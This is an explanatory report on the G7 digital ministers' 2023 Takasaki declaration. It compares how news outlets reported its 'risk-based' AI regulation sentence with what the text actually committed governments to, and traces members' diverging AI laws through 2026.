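# The G7 digital ministers' April 2023 Takasaki declaration and "risk-based" AI regulation

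## The Takasaki meeting and how it was reported

On 30 April 2023 the news agency Reuters reported, in *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023), that the digital ministers of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of wealthy democracies, had agreed that their countries should adopt "risk-based" regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). Risk-based rules grow stricter as the risk of an AI use rises. The report described a joint declaration that the ministers had issued that day in Takasaki, Japan. Outlets from Jakarta to Beirut reprinted or reworded the report, so many readers relied on it instead of the declaration itself. Read literally, it means that the G7 governments had agreed on a common kind of AI regulation before any of them had a comprehensive AI law, but they had agreed to much less if its wording was loose.

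### The G7 and its declarations

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union (EU) also takes part but isn't counted as one of the seven. According to *The G7*, by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the leaders of six of these countries first met in 1975 to coordinate economic policy after the first oil crisis, and Canada joined a year later. The group has no charter or secretariat, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The member that holds the presidency therefore does most of the organising. The presidency rotates every January, and Japan held it in 2023.

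G7 decisions are "not legally binding", according to *The Group of Seven* by Germany's Federal Ministry of Health, but they carry political weight because other countries and international organisations look to them. A ministerial declaration is a joint political statement. Ministers can use one to promise further meetings, start shared work and take a common line in other organisations, and anyone can later compare a government's conduct with what its minister agreed to. But a declaration cannot impose duties on companies or require a parliament to pass a law. The Takasaki declaration therefore did not legally oblige G7 members to act, and any member that wanted risk-based AI regulation still had to adopt it through its own procedures.

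Ministers' meetings also help prepare the yearly leaders' summit. In the months before it, ministers and the leaders' personal envoys, known as sherpas, work out policy that the leaders may then adopt, change or leave aside. Takasaki was one of 15 ministerial meetings that Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed for 2023 around the Hiroshima summit of 19 to 21 May. At the end of the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers only encouraged the leaders to "take note" of their discussions. The leaders went further and launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a programme of work on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

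### The meeting

The ministers met on 29 and 30 April at a convention centre in Takasaki, about 100 km northwest of Tokyo. Three Japanese ministers co-chaired the meeting: Taro Kono (digital transformation), Takeaki Matsumoto (internal affairs and communications) and Yasutoshi Nishimura (economy, trade and industry). India, Indonesia and Ukraine sent representatives as guests, as did five international bodies: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the United Nations, the International Telecommunication Union, the World Bank and the Economic Research Institute for ASEAN and East Asia.

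AI was one of six themes, alongside data flows across borders, secure digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies, and competition in digital markets. Ten of the declaration's 59 paragraphs concern AI governance, and one of its five annexes is an action plan on AI. For Kono, the main result was the agreement to set up an international body for "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese proposal for moving data between countries under safeguards. He began with this agreement in *April 30th Press Conference*. Near the end, he described generative AI as a source of fake news and privacy breaches that made trustworthy data more important.

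The ministry that Matsumoto headed published an attendance list in Japanese, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Ｇ７群馬高崎デジタル・技術大臣会合出席者*, with one representative for each visiting member:

| Member | Representative | Post |
|---|---|---|
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot | Minister for digital transition and telecommunications |
| Germany | Volker Wissing | Federal minister for digital and transport |
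| Italy | Valentino Valentini | Vice minister of enterprises |
| United Kingdom | Paul Scully | Parliamentary under-secretary of state |
| Canada | Francis Bilodeau | Associate deputy minister of innovation, science and economic development |
| United States | Nathaniel Fick | Ambassador at large for cyberspace and digital policy |
| European Union | Margrethe Vestager | Executive vice-president of the European Commission |

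The same names appear in the Japanese ministries' accounts of their bilateral talks, but those accounts alone don't show whether someone more senior led the American, British or Canadian team. Fick clearly led the American team, since a notice of 24 April said he was travelling to Takasaki "to head the U.S. delegation" (U.S. Department of State, *Ambassador Fick's Travel to San Francisco and Japan*, 2023). The British government later told Parliament that its Minister for Tech and the Digital Economy, the post Scully held, had attended and that the UK had agreed to the declaration (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). The evidence for Canada is thinner because it comes only from the attendance list, where Bilodeau is the only Canadian.

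The officials whom headlines called "ministers" included a diplomat and a Canadian civil servant. Their rank does not weaken the declaration, because a G7 text represents governments, not the individuals attending. But it does make it unlikely that those governments decided on new legislation at Takasaki.

### ChatGPT, Italy and the AI Act

The ministers met at a time of unusual public interest in AI. OpenAI, an American company backed by Microsoft, had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in less than three months. Italy took ChatGPT offline in March to investigate a possible breach of data protection rules. It lifted the block on 28 April, the day before the ministers met, and by then other European privacy regulators had opened their own inquiries.

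On Thursday 27 April, three days before the declaration, members of the European Parliament reached a preliminary deal on their version of the AI Act, the EU's planned binding law on AI. The new draft included copyright measures for generative AI. Vestager told Reuters that she expected political agreement on the law within the year. The EU was thus well on its way to a general AI law, while Japan, which chaired the Takasaki meeting, was arguing for something lighter. On the Friday, Nishimura said Japan hoped for agreement on "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation". In Japanese usage, agile governance means rules that governments keep flexible and revise often.

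### What the news agencies and the hosts chose to report

Reuters later updated its story with a fuller version by its reporter in Takasaki. *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (Komiya, 2023) kept the original headline and opening and added remarks by Barrot and Kono. In both versions, the first sentence links the ministers' agreement with the AI Act, which European lawmakers were hurrying to introduce. The second sentence adds that regulation should also "preserve an open and enabling environment" for AI development and be based on democratic values.

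The third sentence matters most for judging the report. In it, Reuters passed on the ministers' own caveat that the policy instruments for reaching trustworthy AI "may vary across G7 members", then added its own judgment that the agreement "sets a landmark for how major countries govern AI". No minister said that, and the closest remark in the story is Vestager's, that the meeting's conclusions showed "we are definitely not alone in this". She said this before the agreement, and as the official in charge of the EU's technology rules, she had good reason to present the G7 as moving toward the EU's approach.

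Reuters quoted the declaration accurately, including its caveat, but the verb "adopt" was Reuters' own. The ministers wrote that they "reassert" that AI policies and regulations should be risk-based, which describes what such rules should be like and does not clearly call for new ones. A reader who reached the third sentence could correct the headline, though the word "landmark" in that sentence supported the headline's reading.

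Japanese news organisations at the meeting led with "responsible" AI instead. Kyodo's *G7 agree to pursue 'responsible AI' amid rapid spread of ChatGPT use* opened with an agreement to promote the "responsible" use of AI, then covered the arrangement for data flows and the action plan. The newspaper Yomiuri had the same lead in its report, which The Washington Post carried as *G-7 digital ministers pledge to promote safe, 'responsible AI'*. Neither report mentioned risk-based regulation in its headline or opening. But Yomiuri reported that the balance between using AI and regulating it was a major focus of the talks, and Matsumoto told reporters afterwards that the ministers recognised "the need to establish appropriate rules".

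Both reports emphasised five principles for governing AI and other new technologies: the rule of law, due process, democracy, respect for human rights, and making use of the opportunities of innovation. Nikkei Asia's *G-7 ministers agree to 'five principles' for assessing AI risks*, published while the meeting was still going on, did the same. The G7's declaration lists the principles outside its AI paragraphs, in a paragraph on emerging technologies in which the ministers acknowledged a need for "agile" governance. Nishimura's ministry, known as METI, called them the "five principles of agile governance" in its own summary. The Japanese press thus emphasised an idea that the Japanese chair favoured, much as Reuters had emphasised one that suited the EU.

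The three host ministries each published a summary on the day the meeting closed, and none mentions risk-based regulation. METI's *"G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma" Held* (2023) lists one result on AI, the action plan for interoperability between "tools for trustworthy AI". These tools cover regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, technical standards and methods of checking AI systems. Interoperability means that different countries' versions of them can work together without being the same. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) and Japan's Digital Agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gumma* (2023) list the plan and also G7 talks on generative AI, to begin "as soon as possible". The hosts partly added that urgency themselves.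 The ministers had written of a near-term need to take stock of generative AI, but they said only that they planned to convene the talks and set no date.

The ministries' silence may mean less than it seems to. Official summaries of this sort list what a meeting has produced, such as a plan, a new body or a date for the next conference, rather than principles that ministers merely repeat. Japan had also gone into the talks hoping to avoid the impression of catch-all regulation, which gave its officials a reason to leave the sentence out. Still, the British answer to Parliament left it out as well, and singled out responsible AI, global AI governance and the action plan. The longer account in the annual white paper of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma*, also omitted it. Even if officials in these governments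 thought they had just agreed on a form of regulation, they did not present it as news.

### How the wording hardened

Some outlets that relied on the Reuters story made the agreement sound firmer than Reuters had. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World ran the agency's text almost unchanged under a new headline, *G7 aim to adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation*, with a line below it about an "agreement to adopt regulation policies". This turned a statement about what governments should do into one about what they intended to do. IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, cited Reuters for the claim that the seven nations were "about to adopt" a risk-based AI regulation, which suggested that a single text was ready for approval.

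The Lebanese outlet Sawt Beirut changed the story most. It kept the headline, *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say*, so the article looks like a plain reprint, but its opening sentence reports that the G7 agreed "to implement" risk-based AI "legislation". To implement something is to carry out a decision already taken, and legislation is narrower than regulation, which can include guidance and rules that an agency issues under existing law. The caveat about varying policy instruments still appears two paragraphs later, where it now contradicts the opening.

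Other outlets kept closer to the source. *G7 nations agree on need for 'risk-based' approach to AI regulation*, in the American trade publication FedScoop, described a declaration "agreeing on the need for" risk-based regulations and quoted the ministers directly. A month later, Cyprus Mail's round-up of national AI policies, *Governments taken by surprise race to regulate AI tools* (2023), repeated "should adopt" and listed the G7 under "Seeking input on regulations".

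Reuters mentioned the Takasaki meeting again when the leaders met in Hiroshima. Near its end, *G7 calls for developing global technical standards for AI* (Reuters, 21 May 2023) summarised the April meeting in one sentence, reporting that the members "said they should adopt 'risk-based' AI rules". This sentence used "said" where earlier coverage had used "agreed", and dropped the word "landmark". It also omitted the earlier caveat, although the article reported that the leaders, too, accepted that approaches to trustworthy AI may vary. The article contrasted the EU's progress towards a law with the United States' caution and Japan's still more accommodating approach.

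The coverage supports three readings of the declaration. The ministers may have agreed on a kind of regulation that every G7 member should adopt, as the Reuters headline suggests. They may have restated a principle they already shared and left each member to write its own rules, as the caveat and the hosts' summaries suggest. Or the plan for talks on generative AI may have mattered more than the sentence on risk, making the declaration important mainly as the start of the Hiroshima AI Process.

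## What the declaration committed governments to

The declaration's wording mostly supports the view that the ministers restated a principle and left each member to write its own rules. Its ten paragraphs on AI governance contain few commitments (G7, 2023). In them, the ministers mostly state shared opinions, including the one behind the Reuters headline, or praise work that other bodies had already begun.

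### The AI paragraphs in order

In paragraphs 39 and 40, the ministers recalled that the G7 began discussing AI principles in 2016 and that this helped lead to the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, a non-binding set of principles for trustworthy AI. They also recalled supporting the 2020 launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which runs practical AI projects. In paragraph 41, they called for cooperation on technical standards and welcomed existing work. In paragraph 42, they repeated their commitment to "human-centric and trustworthy AI" and opposed using AI to undermine democratic values or suppress free expression.

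Paragraph 43 stresses interoperability between AI governance frameworks and adds, in the same sentence, the caveat that Reuters quoted, that policy instruments may vary across members. The ministers also supported developing tools for trustworthy AI and wrote that they "intend to work together" to support the OECD's comparison of existing frameworks. In paragraph 44 they committed to helping small firms, start-ups and academics take part in the organisations that write technical standards.

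The sentence on risk comes in paragraph 45. In paragraph 46 the ministers added that AI rules should suit the context in which people use AI, including the place and the sector. In paragraph 47 they recognised a need to take stock of generative AI and planned G7 talks about it, and in paragraph 48 they endorsed the action plan in Annex 5.

| Verbs | Paragraphs | What they ask of governments |
|---|---|---|
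| Recognise, stress, welcome, commend | 41, 43, 46, 47 | Nothing beyond holding the opinion |
| Reaffirm, reassert | 42, 45 | To keep to positions they say they already hold |
| Support, encourage, are committed to, resolve | 43, 44 | To back work on standards and tools, as much or as little as each chooses |
| Intend to, plan to | 43, 47 | To support the OECD's comparison and hold talks on generative AI |
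| Endorse | 48 | To accept the action plan in Annex 5 |

The declaration's AI paragraphs set no date for any future action, but other parts were more specific. The ministers committed to a new body on data flows, which they hoped to launch "in the coming months", and promised to report on progress to later G7 meetings. They also planned a summit on digital competition for autumn 2023 and a report on countering disinformation for a United Nations forum in Kyoto the same year.

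### Paragraph 45 and the Reuters lead

The ministers wrote in paragraph 45 that "AI policies and regulations should be risk-based and forward-looking". They set a standard for AI rules without asking anyone to adopt them. A government with no AI law and only voluntary guidance would meet this standard, as long as the guidance was stricter where the risk was higher. A law that placed the same burdens on a spam filter and a cancer-diagnosis system would not meet it, and neither would a general halt to AI development, which Barrot had rejected in comments to Reuters.

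The ministers wrote that regulation should be risk-based "to preserve" an open and enabling environment. Openness was part of the purpose of regulating by risk, because if strict rules apply only to risky uses, developers of everything else can carry on with little interference. Reuters also changed this link between risk and openness. It reported that G7 nations should adopt risk-based regulation, then added, "But such regulation should also" preserve an open and enabling environment. The word "but" suggests a compromise between control and openness.

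The same sentence also gives mitigating AI's risks as an aim, so the ministers were not simply arguing for lighter rules. In the declaration, "risk-based" limits regulation as much as it justifies it, though someone who read only the Reuters story would take it as the restrictive half of a compromise. Judging by the text alone, the phrase about openness wasn't a late concession either, because the ministers had already used it in paragraph 40 to describe the OECD AI Principles.

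Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, also saw little convergence on rules. In CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, written after the Hiroshima summit, Habuka noted that the G7 texts "do not attempt to harmonize" the members' approaches, and pointed to paragraph 46 and the caveat. But Habuka left out the caveat's opening words when quoting it, which makes it sound as though the "common vision and goal" might vary between members. In the full sentence, the ministers claim to share that vision and goal, and only the approaches and policy instruments vary.

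### Earlier uses of "risk-based"

The word "reassert" presented the principle as something the ministers had already agreed, but earlier G7 texts offer little support for this. The digital ministers' May 2022 declaration mentions AI only in its last paragraph, which welcomes Japan's intention to work on "a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence" the following year. The main text of their 2021 declaration uses "risk-based", but about companies taking steps to keep their users safe online.

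The G7 leaders' main statement on AI before 2023, the *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), lists twelve commitments, including research funding, retraining for workers and privacy protection. None of them makes regulation depend on risk, and neither does the main text of the statement on AI that the G7 innovation ministers (2018) issued in Montreal that March.

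None of these four texts contains a G7 precedent. One could still exist in the G7's documents from 2016, 2017, 2019 or 2020, or in the leaders' communiqués of 2021 and 2022. The drafters may also have chosen "reassert" only to avoid repeating "We reaffirm" from the previous sentence, not to refer to an earlier G7 statement.

The United States and the EU, however, had agreed on almost the same sentence in September 2021, at the first meeting of their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy. The *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council Inaugural Joint Statement* (White House, 2021) says that policy and regulatory measures should be "based on, and proportionate to the risks" that different uses of AI pose. This is clearer than paragraph 45 because it ties the strictness of a rule to how people use AI.

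Five months before the G7 ministers' declaration, the United States and the European Union had similarly combined a shared principle with room for different instruments. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) said that both were "pursuing risk-based approaches" but might disagree about regulation, including who should be responsible for assessing risk, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how to balance regulation against voluntary measures.

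At the OECD, people used the phrase to describe a trend. The OECD's *Can countries come together to manage AI risks?* (2023), a notice for a session held a month before Takasaki, said governments and others were "converging around the use of risk-based approaches". Digital Watch's *Realizing trustworthy AI through stakeholder collaboration* (2022), an account of a workshop on the OECD principles, reported the same convergence and divided the approach into defining, assessing, treating and governing risk. According to CSIS, the principles themselves recommend systematic risk management, but as advice to the people who develop and operate AI, not as a rule for how governments should regulate it.

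The ministers therefore had good reason to treat the idea as familiar. But Japan, the United Kingdom and Canada were not parties to the US-EU statements, so Takasaki may have been the first time the whole G7 endorsed it. If so, the declaration widened support for an existing principle but did not create a new kind of rule.

### The "five principles" in paragraph 34

The "five principles" that Japanese newspapers emphasised come from paragraph 34, which concerns emerging technologies generally and does not name AI. The ministers acknowledged a need for governance and legal frameworks that would put four of them into practice, including the rule of law and respect for human rights. They added "while harnessing the opportunities of innovation", which is grammatically a condition on how governments should apply those four, though the newspapers counted it as the fifth principle.

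Nikkei Asia departed furthest from the text when its headline called these principles "for assessing AI risks". None of the five provides a way to assess risk. A regulator could respect due process and democracy and still have no way to decide whether a hiring program was more dangerous than a chatbot.

In paragraph 34, the ministers cautiously acknowledged "the need for a possible common approach", drawing on the work of the Taskforce on Governance for a Digitalized Society, a group of academics and practitioners from G7 countries. According to CSIS, the taskforce had proposed a full package for governing systems that join software to the physical world, including certification, enforcement and liability rules. The ministers adopted none of that package in paragraph 34.

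### The dispute over consistent rules

Earlier drafts were apparently more ambitious. On 19 April, The Japan Times reported on a draft in which the ministers called for faster research into generative AI and aimed to draw up an action plan on AI governance. Yomiuri gave more detail the next day in an article published in English as Asia News Network's *G7 digital ministers to adopt action plan on AI* (2023). It reported that countries were regulating AI separately under their own legal systems, and that G7 members aimed "to create coherent governance, sharing technology and evaluation criteria".

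After the meeting, Yomiuri reported that this aim had caused a dispute. According to its account, published by Asia News Network (2023) on 2 May, drafts it obtained in mid-April included a policy of seeking consistent AI rules across the G7. Negotiators also considered a phrase about assessing AI models under common standards but left it out of the final declaration. Unnamed sources told Yomiuri that Europe "strongly resisted" the policy on consistent rules. At Takasaki, the EU tried to make intergovernmental talks on AI rules a "long-term goal", and the members settled the dispute by including the word "interoperability" at Japan's initiative.

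Yomiuri also reported that the drafts were meant to strike a balance, as some members were quickly tightening their rules on ChatGPT and others worried that too much regulation would slow the technology. It said the Europeans were "believed to have been concerned" that Japan and the United States, both wary of regulation, would hold the talks back and make it harder for Europe to impose its own tough rules.

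This account deserves some caution because it comes from one newspaper in the host country, relies on unnamed sources, and quotes no European official on the dispute. The claim about European motives is even less well supported, because Yomiuri does not identify who believed it. The claim is still plausible, since the EU was close to finishing its own AI law and opponents could have used a G7 promise of consistent rules to argue for weakening that law.

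Nikkei Asia's reporting partly supports Yomiuri's account that the ministers removed more demanding language. During the meeting, Nikkei reported that the G7 had agreed to a plan for uniform standards, so that countries' assessments of AI risk would not diverge even if their regulations did. It also expected the statement to call for human supervision of AI and defences against cyberattacks. The final AI paragraphs contain none of these. Either the text changed late or Nikkei was working from an old draft, and both possibilities are consistent with Yomiuri's account.

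A trace of the common standards remains in paragraph 43, where the ministers wrote that tools for trustworthy AI "can allow for the comparable assessment and evaluation of AI systems". This is much weaker than a policy of common standards, because two countries can compare their test results without using the same test or requiring the same score, and "can allow" doesn't oblige them to compare results at all.

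Yomiuri's account of the drafting, if correct, is evidence against reading the Reuters headline literally. Reuters linked the agreement to the EU's AI Act, but Europe had reportedly opposed a commitment to consistent rules. Yomiuri's account does not cover the risk-based sentence itself, so it remains unclear who proposed it or whether anyone objected.

### The action plan in Annex 5

Interoperability was the main subject of the officials who prepared the meeting's work on AI, according to slides by an official of Japan's internal affairs ministry, Nishigata, in *Greetings from Hosting Government*. Annex 5 is where the ministers set out what they would do about it. In its five points, the G7 ministers agreed to:

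1. Support the role of interoperable tools in promoting trustworthy AI.
2. Raise awareness of international technical standards for AI, help people take part in writing them and encourage their adoption.
3. "Endeavor to promote dialogue" through a workshop or roundtable on governance frameworks and on tools such as risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. Experts from G7 members would discuss obstacles to trustworthy AI, support for small firms that operate internationally, and cooperation across borders.
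4. Welcome work with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, on ways to measure and improve trustworthiness, and strengthen cooperation on future policy needs, including those of generative AI.
5. Seek more engagement with developing and emerging economies so that they adopt and carry out the OECD AI Principles.

The plan has no deadlines or budget, names no government or official as responsible for any item, and includes no way to enforce the promises and no duty to report on them. Its only distinct event is the workshop, and the ministers promised only to "endeavor" to promote dialogue through one.

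The plan's title also differs between versions. The English title refers to interoperability "between tools for trustworthy AI", while the provisional Japanese translation, the G7's *AI ガバナンスの相互運用性を促進等するためのアクションプラン*, refers to the interoperability of AI governance. A summary by Japan's Cabinet Office, *G７デジタル・技術大臣会合の閣僚宣言における「責任あるAIとAIガバナンス」のポイント*, gives a different English title, "between AI governance frameworks", which may be left over from an earlier draft. The plan therefore sounded broader to Japanese readers, since making countries' systems of governance work together is harder than making their tests and standards do so. The same summary reports that AI policy and regulation should rest on democratic values but, like the other Japanese summaries, leaves out "risk-based".

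CSIS pointed out that the G7 texts do not explain how technical standards relate to regulation. Even if tools were fully interoperable, a company that met an international standard could still face different legal duties in each G7 country, because each government decides whether meeting the standard satisfies its law.

### Which promises anyone could check

Non-binding texts can still influence policy, partly because critics can embarrass a government that ignores its promise. This works best when outsiders can tell whether the government kept the promise, and few of the promises on AI are specific enough for that.

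In paragraph 47 of the declaration, the ministers planned talks on generative AI. In a statement of 7 September 2023, the ministers of the G7 (2023) wrote that they were building on their April discussions, and they endorsed an OECD report on generative AI's risks and opportunities. This closely matches the plan in paragraph 47, although by then the G7 leaders had given the work its own mandate.

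Whether the promised workshop took place is also checkable in principle, but it remains unresolved. Nishigata repeated the promise after the Hiroshima summit without giving a date or saying the workshop had been held. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted G7 Declaration including Action Plan for promoting global interoperability*, an entry in a policy tracker, records that the G7 leaders adopted the action plan on 20 May 2023, which gave it more political weight but no timetable. The four pieces of work that the G7 ministers endorsed that September do not include a workshop on interoperability. The workshop may still have taken place, since experts can hold one without publishing anything.

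The promise to support the OECD's work is harder to judge. *OECD.AI work promoting interoperability of AI risk management frameworks* (Caira, 2023), a presentation by an OECD analyst in July 2023, describes work of the kind the ministers had promised to support. But the ministers had praised the OECD's "work to date", so the work was under way before Takasaki and might well have continued without them. The promises to raise awareness of standards and engage with developing economies are vaguer still, because the ministers set no baseline or target for measuring progress.

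Compliance with paragraph 45 can be judged only by the policies that members adopt. The paragraph does not require a government to pass an AI law, and almost any law that distinguishes between higher and lower risks would comply. How much the principle constrains governments therefore depends on what each of them means by "risk-based".

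## Whether "risk-based" meant a common kind of regulation

Every G7 government accepted the declaration's sentence on risk, but in 2023 each could apply "risk-based" to the rules it already preferred, so the sentence did not commit them to one kind of regulation. The laws and policies they have adopted since then differ widely.

### The case for a shared commitment

The EU had the clearest idea of what "risk-based" meant. The European Commission organised its 2021 draft of the AI Act around levels of risk, and EU legislators kept that structure in the final law. The European Union's *Recital 26* (2024), one of the law's introductory explanatory paragraphs, says that its rules should match "the intensity and scope of the risks" that AI systems create. A European official who saw the term in a G7 text could reasonably take it as support for the EU's approach.

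In a commentary for CSIS, Hiroki Habuka grouped Canada with the EU and its G7 members, France, Germany and Italy, as promoters of comprehensive and binding AI rules. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred guidance for particular sectors. So four of the seven countries favoured binding law when the ministers met. This supports the Reuters headline better than anything in the declaration does.

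Margrethe Vestager's remark that the EU was "definitely not alone in this" is weaker evidence, because it isn't clear what "this" referred to. She also told Komiya that the AI Act would bring obligations such as labelling AI-generated images and music, so she may have meant that other governments were ready to legislate too. But she may only have meant that they shared the EU's worries.

FedScoop connected the G7's wording with American policy. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called it the "gold standard" the week before the declaration. FedScoop noted only that the G7's reference to risk came after the framework, and quoted nobody saying the drafters had drawn on it. Still, the link shows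 that American officials could endorse the phrase without accepting anything like the AI Act.

FedScoop also contrasted the declaration with the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* of October 2022, which took a rights-based approach. Under that approach, people are entitled to certain protections, such as being told that an automated system is in use, even where serious harm is unlikely. A risk-based approach instead makes protections depend on how likely and how serious the harm is. The term "risk-based" therefore did have some meaning, because there was an alternative. But the G7 ministers did not choose between the two, since they also wrote that AI policies should protect human rights.

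### What Nishimura and Barrot wanted

Nishimura, the Japanese industry minister, had hoped for agile governance instead of "preemptive, catch-all regulation". He could accept "risk-based" without giving up that aim, because a law that leaves most uses of AI alone is not a catch-all. EU officials could say that the AI Act was such a law.

His objection to "preemptive" rules was harder to reconcile with the EU's plans. The draft AI Act would require companies to meet legal requirements before selling certain systems, while agile governance depends more on changing the rules as problems appear. The ministers' call for "forward-looking" AI rules did not settle this difference, because the term could mean preventing expected harms or leaving room for technology that governments cannot yet foresee.

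Jean-Noël Barrot, the French digital minister, took a position between the two. He told Komiya that innovation should continue "within certain guardrails that democracies have to set", and that a pause in AI development was the wrong response. He also said France would provide some exceptions for small AI developers under the EU law. An exception based on a company's size does not follow from regulating by risk, since a biased hiring tool harms a job applicant just as much if a start-up made it. Even a government that supported the AI Act wanted to balance risk against the cost of compliance.

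Nishimura and Barrot probably agreed that governments should neither halt AI development nor place the same burdens on every use of it. Their remarks do not show that they agreed on whether the limits should be law or apply before harm occurs.

### Who judges the risk

Habuka warned policymakers to be "cautious about using the term 'risk-based'" because the EU and the United States used it differently. The AI Act sorts systems into four categories according to their purpose and who uses them:

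- Unacceptable risk, which the law bans, such as social scoring by governments.
- High risk, such as systems in critical infrastructure that could endanger people's lives or health.
- Limited risk.
- Minimal or low risk.

Under the NIST framework, an organisation assesses each system separately, considering how likely a harmful event is and how much damage it would do.

EU legislators also considered the scale of possible harm when they drew up their categories, so the two approaches do not rest on different ideas of risk. They differ in who judges the risk. In the EU, legislators judge a whole class of uses in advance and attach legal duties to it. Under the NIST framework, the organisation judges its own system and also decides how much risk it will tolerate, because NIST sets no limit.

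Suppose two employers use the same program to sort job applications. One receives 30 applications a year, and a manager reads them all whatever score the program gives. The other receives 200,000 and automatically rejects the lower-scoring half. Under the NIST framework, the second employer should find a much greater risk and take more precautions. Under the 2021 draft of the AI Act, the program would be high-risk for both employers because they use it for recruitment.

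With legal categories, companies know in advance what they must do and regulators can enforce the rules, but the rules can burden a harmless system in a listed area and miss a dangerous one outside it. Assessing systems individually reflects each system's circumstances better, but it relies on organisations that have an interest in finding the risk low.

Habuka concluded that the shared meaning of "risk-based" may differ little from the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportional. This may go slightly too far, since the term does rule out placing equal burdens on every system. But if he is broadly right, the ministers endorsed an idea that few governments would dispute.

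### A tool that screens job applicants

In 2023, "risk-based" regulation could have very different legal effects on the same system, such as a program that ranks CVs and rejects the lowest-scoring applicants. The main danger of such a program is discrimination. The European Union (2024) later wrote in the final AI Act that these systems "may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination", for example against women, some age groups and people with disabilities.

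The European Union's draft AI Act listed recruitment software as high-risk. Suppliers would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the software met the requirements before selling it. Suppliers that broke these rules could be fined. None of this was yet law in April 2023, although EU data protection law already restricted important decisions made entirely by machine.

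**United States.** No federal law specifically covered AI in hiring. A company could follow the NIST framework by studying how employers would use the program, testing it for bias and deciding what to fix, or it could ignore the framework without penalty. Laws against discrimination applied however risky the company thought the program was. Sustainable Investor's *G7 Ministers Outline Actions to Contain AI Risks* noted that four federal agencies had issued a joint statement in the week before the declaration. The agencies said that their existing legal powers covered automated systems. Some local rules were stricter. In July 2023, for example, New York City began enforcing a law that required bias audits of hiring tools.

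**United Kingdom.** The government's white paper of March 2023 proposed five general principles, including fairness and transparency, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own areas. At first, the regulators would have no new legal duty to do so. The hiring program would come under equality and data protection law, and regulators could pay more attention to it than to less risky uses. In *Responsible AI and Global AI Governance*, a law firm's commentary on the Takasaki declaration, Whittaker noted that this differed from the EU's approach and warned that companies might have to deal with several complex, diverging sets of rules.

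Japan's government relied on voluntary guidelines that encouraged companies to consider an AI system's benefits and possible harms. Laws on personal information and employment still applied to the hiring program, but its maker did not have to show that the program met any AI-specific requirements before selling it.

All four governments could say they treated the program according to its risk, but only the EU planned to make AI-specific legal requirements a condition of selling it. Elsewhere, a rejected applicant had to rely mainly on general laws, usually after the harm had occurred.

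### What members did next

If the ministers had agreed on one kind of regulation, their governments should have moved towards similar laws. The main steps since April 2023 show little sign of this:

| Member | Position in April 2023 | Main steps since |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, including France, Germany and Italy | Draft AI Act | 1 August 2024: the AI Act enters into force. 27 July 2026: an amendment takes effect, postponing most duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. 2 December 2026: a new ban on AI "nudification" apps begins to apply. |
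| Canada | Bill with binding duties for "high-impact" AI systems | 6 January 2025: the bill lapses when the parliamentary session ends. |
| Japan | Voluntary guidelines | 28 May 2025: parliament passes a law to promote AI. It lets the government investigate harms and advise companies, but sets no fines. |
| United Kingdom | White paper relying on existing regulators | 17 July 2024: a new government says it will seek to legislate for developers of the most powerful AI models. |
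| United States | Voluntary NIST framework and existing laws | 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results. 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes the order. 11 December 2025: Trump orders federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. 19 November 2026: Trump tells Asia-Pacific leaders that the US will oppose regulation that would "stifle" AI. |

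The Canadian, Japanese and British entries end in 2024 or 2025, so they show the direction those governments took, not their exact position in December 2026. Elections also changed the government in the United States and the United Kingdom, and a later government's choices are poor evidence of what its predecessor meant at Takasaki. Those choices do show how little the declaration bound anyone.

The EU went furthest, choosing binding rules while most AI initiatives around the world consisted of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. But the strictest of those rules for ordinary business uses, the high-risk duties, have yet to apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date for employment systems to December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus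 enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU's special requirements for the hiring program will therefore begin more than four and a half years after the Takasaki meeting, unless legislators postpone them again.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national systems for checking compliance, which had made the burden on companies heavier than expected. It also uses the idea of risk to narrow the law. It says the old definition of a "safety component" could extend the high-risk category "beyond what is justified by the risk-based approach". The new definition excludes software meant only for convenience or better performance.

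The same amendment banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. White & Case also reported that the amendment extended relief for small companies, such as simpler documentation and lower penalties, to somewhat larger ones. So the EU was easing burdens by company size, as Barrot had wanted in 2023, while still calling its law risk-based.

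### Trump's position in November 2026

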